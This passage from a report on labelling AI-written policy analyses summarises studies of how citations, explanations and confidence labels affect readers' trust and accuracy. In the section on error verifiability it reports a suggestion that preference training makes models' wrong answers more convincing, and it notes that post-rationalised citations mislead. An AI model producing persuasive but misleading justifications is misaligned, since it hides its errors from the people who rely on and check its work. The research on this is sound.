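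The database would also be most useful once it covered many sources, so the first builders would get little feedback about which design choices worked. Even with a complete database, people could still disagree about how far to trust a source. Whether one report cites another is largely a matter of fact, but a transport economist and a motorists' association might give the Stockholm study different weight. Recording objections beside each connection would at least let readers see the dispute.

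Forethought's proposal is a sketch and includes no test of the whole system. It recommends starting with parts that would be useful on their own, such as a program that splits and tags claims, or a version of Wikipedia that records more about where its claims come from. For congestion charges, a group of cities could begin with a shared database listing each relevant study's design, population, results and known criticisms.

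Another of Forethought's proposals, "reliability tracking", would compare the past predictions of people and organisations with what happened. Applying it to consequence analyses would give the time horizon field a practical use. When the city publishes its shop survey in June 2029, a tracking service could score the forecast that more shops would be empty, even if the company that supplied the model has withdrawn it by then.

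## What labels do to readers

Even correct labels in the congestion-charge chain help the city only if they change what the official thinks or does. Researchers measure such changes in three ways. Trust is how much people say they believe a system or an answer. Reliance is how much they act on it, for instance by copying its conclusion into a budget. Accuracy is how often they reach the right answer.

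Labels help only if readers rely less on the weak claims than on the strong ones. A label can lower readers' trust in an analysis without having this effect. An official who sees "speculation" beside the link from school attendance to adult earnings might say that the analysis is less convincing but still count the earnings as a benefit of the charge. Another official might become suspicious of all five links and ignore the Stockholm findings along with the guesses. That official would rely less on the analysis, but their conclusions might be no more accurate.

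### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that shows the claims in a model's answer beside the claims in the research papers the answer is about. It works in three steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each paper into single claims. A program attaches similar sentences from the same paper to each claim as its evidence.
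2. When a user asks a question, a model writes an answer, and a second request to a model splits the answer into claims.
3. The software selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with answer claims that have the same meaning.

Claims from the papers appear on coloured cards, teal if the answer includes them and red if it omits them. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. The list of omissions would be a useful addition to the label record. If the official's model had retrieved a study in which a charge had no effect on asthma and then left it out, the official would see that finding on a red card.

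PaperTrail does not separate inference from speculation. An answer claim without a match could be an invention, a reasonable conclusion or a fact from a paper outside the collection, and users cannot easily tell which.

The researchers tested the interface with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars missions, with a suggested time of 20 minutes per draft. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary citations for the other, where clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the source passage.

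| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The falls in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the other differences were not. PaperTrail made people trust the model less but did not measurably change how much of its text they kept.

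The measure of reliance is crude, however. It compares the draft with the edited text, ignoring common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer text)

Someone who corrects "rose" to "fell" in a draft with 150 counted words gets a reliance score of 1 − 1/150, or 0.993, while someone who leaves the mistake scores 1. Nobody graded the edited texts, so the study cannot show whether PaperTrail made them more accurate.

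Trust may also have fallen partly because PaperTrail annoyed people, rather than because it exposed errors. With both interfaces, people who rated usability lower also tended to trust the model less (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73). More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time, and several complained about slow responses. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". An official with a week to do the work might use the same information differently.

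### Sources, explanations and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine believed its responses showed, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers. One participant said that a citation implies the information came from that source. A post-rationalised citation, which the model adds after reaching its answer, would mislead this reader even if the source supported the claim.

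In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations in 2024, and the search engine Perplexity had supplied the links.

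| Shown with Theta's answer | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, as a good label should. But the improvement was modest, and even with sources alone, 68 percent of people followed Theta to the wrong answer. Average confidence in those cases was also higher with sources (5.43 out of 7) than with neither sources nor explanations (4.92).

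Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, an explanation raises accuracy overall if the model is right more than about 57 percent of the time. Some links in a consequence analysis may be more reliable than this and others less reliable, and an explanation is more dangerous beside a speculative link.

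Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so the difference may arise because careful people clicked more. Most of those who opened a source still got the answer wrong, which is discouraging because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

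Visible contradictions also made people more careful. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the contradictory responses and 83.3 percent of the consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to put labels side by side, where a reader can spot a likelihood of 0.95 next to "one city, second-hand figure".

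### Citations that nobody opens

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers. To add valid citations, software then searched Google for pages that matched the answer and attached one or five of them, so GPT-4 had not used even these pages to write the answer. Some participants instead got random citations taken from other people's questions.

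Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Participants could see a page's address by moving the mouse over the citation number, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent), so much of the extra trust must have come from the citation number itself.

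The researchers report that even random citations raised trust. But when people had looked at the address of a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Looking may have removed the gain in trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look. The researchers also appear to have treated all 3,000 or so ratings as independent in their statistical tests, although each person gave about ten. This makes the overall effect of citations seem more certain than it is.

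*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, people trusted AI search less than traditional search. Links and citations raised their trust in AI search, even when these were incorrect or invented.

These findings are compatible with the benefits Kim and colleagues found, because their study used good sources and counted correct answers, whereas the other two studies measured trust. Almost any source can raise trust, but a good one can also help the minority of readers who open it, and perhaps some who do not. An "evidence" label in a consequence analysis would probably affect readers in much the same way, so the city should have someone check the label before the official sees it.

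### Whether a justification exposes an error

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure of how well a model's justification helps someone tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability. One rater judges an answer without its justification, and the same or another rater judges it with the justification. The measure averages four rates:

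v_bal = (A + B + C + D) / 4

Each letter is the share of correct verdicts, with the justification available, on one group of answers:

- **A:** wrong answers that a rater had accepted without the justification
- **B:** wrong answers that a rater had rejected without it
- **C:** right answers that a rater had rejected without it
- **D:** right answers that a rater had accepted without it

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a rater accepts everything. The rater's verdicts are 90 percent accurate, but A and B are 0 while C and D are 1, so v_bal is 0.5. Random guessing would also score 0.5, and a justification that always led to the right verdict would score 1.

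The researchers first tried the task on 19 undergraduates, using 40 competition-level mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9 percent with one. In this small sample, there was no sign that the justifications helped people who could work on the problems themselves.

Three small language models did the rating in all the later experiments. They agreed moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5 in the settings the researchers chose. The researchers tested that agreement only on mathematics, so the results below describe what helps models judge an answer and may not apply to people.

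Zhu and colleagues rewrote the justifications for three open models' answers in several ways without changing the answers. The table shows the range of changes in v_bal for the three models.

| Change to the justification | Primary-school mathematics | Questions about popular misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
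| More formal style | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Notes on where other answers disagree | +0.027 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Fact-checking notes on single claims | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing only the style did not reliably help on either set of questions, and in mathematics it made errors harder to detect. Adding information helped when it suited the subject. Comparing several answers exposes mistakes in a calculation but is less useful for checking facts. One reason may be that models often repeat the same false answer, as they did in the earlier tests on policy effects.

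The fact-checking notes are the closest match to the label record. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each claim in the justification to be correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the software inserted notes beside flagged claims. The results are encouraging for claim-by-claim labels that come from a source other than the model that wrote the text. But the gains were small, and the largest in the table raised a score from 0.636 to 0.705. The method also needs a checker that knows the facts, and no model can check whether shops will close by 2029.

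Among seven models, the most accurate tended to produce the justifications that were hardest to judge (lowest v_bal), mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. Another possible reason is that strong models make mistakes mostly on hard problems, where errors are difficult for anyone to find. In either case, a city that buys a more accurate model cannot assume that the model's remaining mistakes will be easy to see.

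### Confidence displays

Showing a likelihood beside each claim can make readers' trust more realistic without improving their decisions. According to Palod and colleagues, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found this in 2020 with an older kind of AI system. When people saw the system's confidence scores, their trust matched its reliability better, but their decisions were no more accurate. They could not tell which of the answers with the same score were wrong.

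Accurate labels may not help a reader decide which claims to accept. Suppose an analysis contains ten claims labelled 90 percent likely to be true, of which nine are true, and ten labelled 60 percent, of which six are true. A reader who must accept or reject each claim should accept all twenty, because each is more likely to be true than false. The reader will be right fifteen times, as often as someone who accepted every claim without seeing the labels.

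The labels become useful if the reader has time to check a few claims. On average, five claims from the 60 percent group will include two false ones, compared with 0.5 for five claims from the 90 percent group. The labels also help when accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. If the city would lose a lot of money by relying on a false claim, the official could reject the whole 60 percent group.

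Studies of language models have had mixed results. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, doubtful wording helped people estimate a model's accuracy when the wording matched the model's internal probability. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which confidence highlighting helped users catch errors. In another study they cite, marking uncertain words made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it often slowed them down and did not reliably help them follow advice only when it was right.

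Zhu and colleagues also had models reword their least confident justifications to sound uncertain. In most cases, hedging all of the justifications or none worked better than hedging only the doubtful ones, and the gain in v_bal was usually below 0.02. The raters were again language models. The models' confidence often failed to identify their wrong answers, so showing it to readers in any form could not have helped them much.

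### When only some claims carry a label

Labelling some claims may lead readers to trust unlabelled ones more than they should. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. They studied news rather than model output, but a consequence analysis with warnings on only a few causal links would create a similar situation.

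When a checker flags some claims in a report as unsupported, readers can reasonably trust the remaining claims somewhat more. Suppose sources support 60 of a report's 100 claims, and a checker flags 20 of the 40 unsupported ones. Of the 80 unflagged claims, 60 have support, so the supported share has risen from 60 to 75 percent. A reader who treated all 80 as verified would be wrong about 20 of them. If the checker had read only the first half of the report, the unflagged claims in the second half would deserve no extra trust.

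The obvious remedy is to label every claim, with "not checked" as one of the options. Positive labels may also have the opposite effect from warnings, making readers trust unlabelled claims less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants who had seen other answers with sources wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without any. One called the absence of links "a red flag". These comments suggest that a missing source can count against a claim once readers have learned to expect one, although the comments are not a test of the implied truth effect.

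### Labels that nobody reads

A label on every sentence could solve that problem, but few people want to read seven fields for each of several hundred claims. One PaperTrail participant called the interface "cluttered" on a small laptop screen. Participants rated their mental workload almost the same with PaperTrail as with ordinary citations (4.12 and 4.10), so the extra detail did not clearly tire them, though they may have ignored much of it.

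Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend starting with a simple indicator and letting readers open the details when they need them. This would reduce the clutter, but only some readers will click to see the details. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation. In the congestion charge analysis, the most important labels could go in a sentence at the top: "The effects on school attendance and earnings are speculation; no study was retrieved for either." The full table could follow for anyone who wants to check it.

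Readers who know the subject may need less detail. Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with exam problems in which participants said how familiar they were with each one. Participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time were right 47.4 percent of the time with only the model's answer and 64.0 percent with arguments for and against it. Those who said they knew the answer were right 80.0 percent of the time with only the model's answer and 61.5 percent with the arguments. These figures are rough, because each comes from a fraction of the 200 or so judgements in its condition, but they suggest that a transport economist and a newly elected councillor could benefit from different amounts of detail.

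### When the evidence label is wrong

A false "retrieved evidence" label could do more harm than no label, because people trust citations without opening them. Whether a labelling system does harm overall depends on how often it makes this mistake. Suppose readers accept 60 percent of unsupported claims when nothing has a label. With labels, they accept 80 percent of the unsupported claims that wrongly carry an evidence label and 30 percent of those correctly marked as speculation. If m is the share of unsupported claims with the wrong label, the share that readers accept is:

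0.8m + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.3 + 0.5m

This is higher than 60 percent only if m is above 0.6. With these invented figures, even a fairly inaccurate system would reduce the number of unsupported claims that readers accept. The citation audits described earlier do not show what m is in practice, because they measure how many cited statements lack support, whereas m is the share of unsupported statements that get an evidence label.

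An average can also hide the error that matters most. Nineteen correct labels will not help if the only wrong one is on the claim that determines whether the city introduces the charge. Readers could discover the mistake by opening the source, but the experiments suggest that most will not.

### Testing labels on a causal chain

None of the experiments in this section gave people a causal chain with its links labelled as evidence, inference or speculation. Most used questions with known answers, and PaperTrail's participants edited summaries and arguments about research papers. The experiment with Homeland Security analysts in the first section came closer, but it was small and did not isolate the effect of separating information from judgements.

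A direct test would use policies whose effects researchers have measured but the participating officials are unlikely to know. Each official could read the same analysis without labels, with correct labels, or with an evidence label wrongly attached to one speculative link. They would then estimate the probability of each link and decide which effects to include in a budget. Comparing their estimates with the measured effects would show whether the labels improved accuracy, and the version with the wrong label would show how much a single error can distort estimates and budget decisions.
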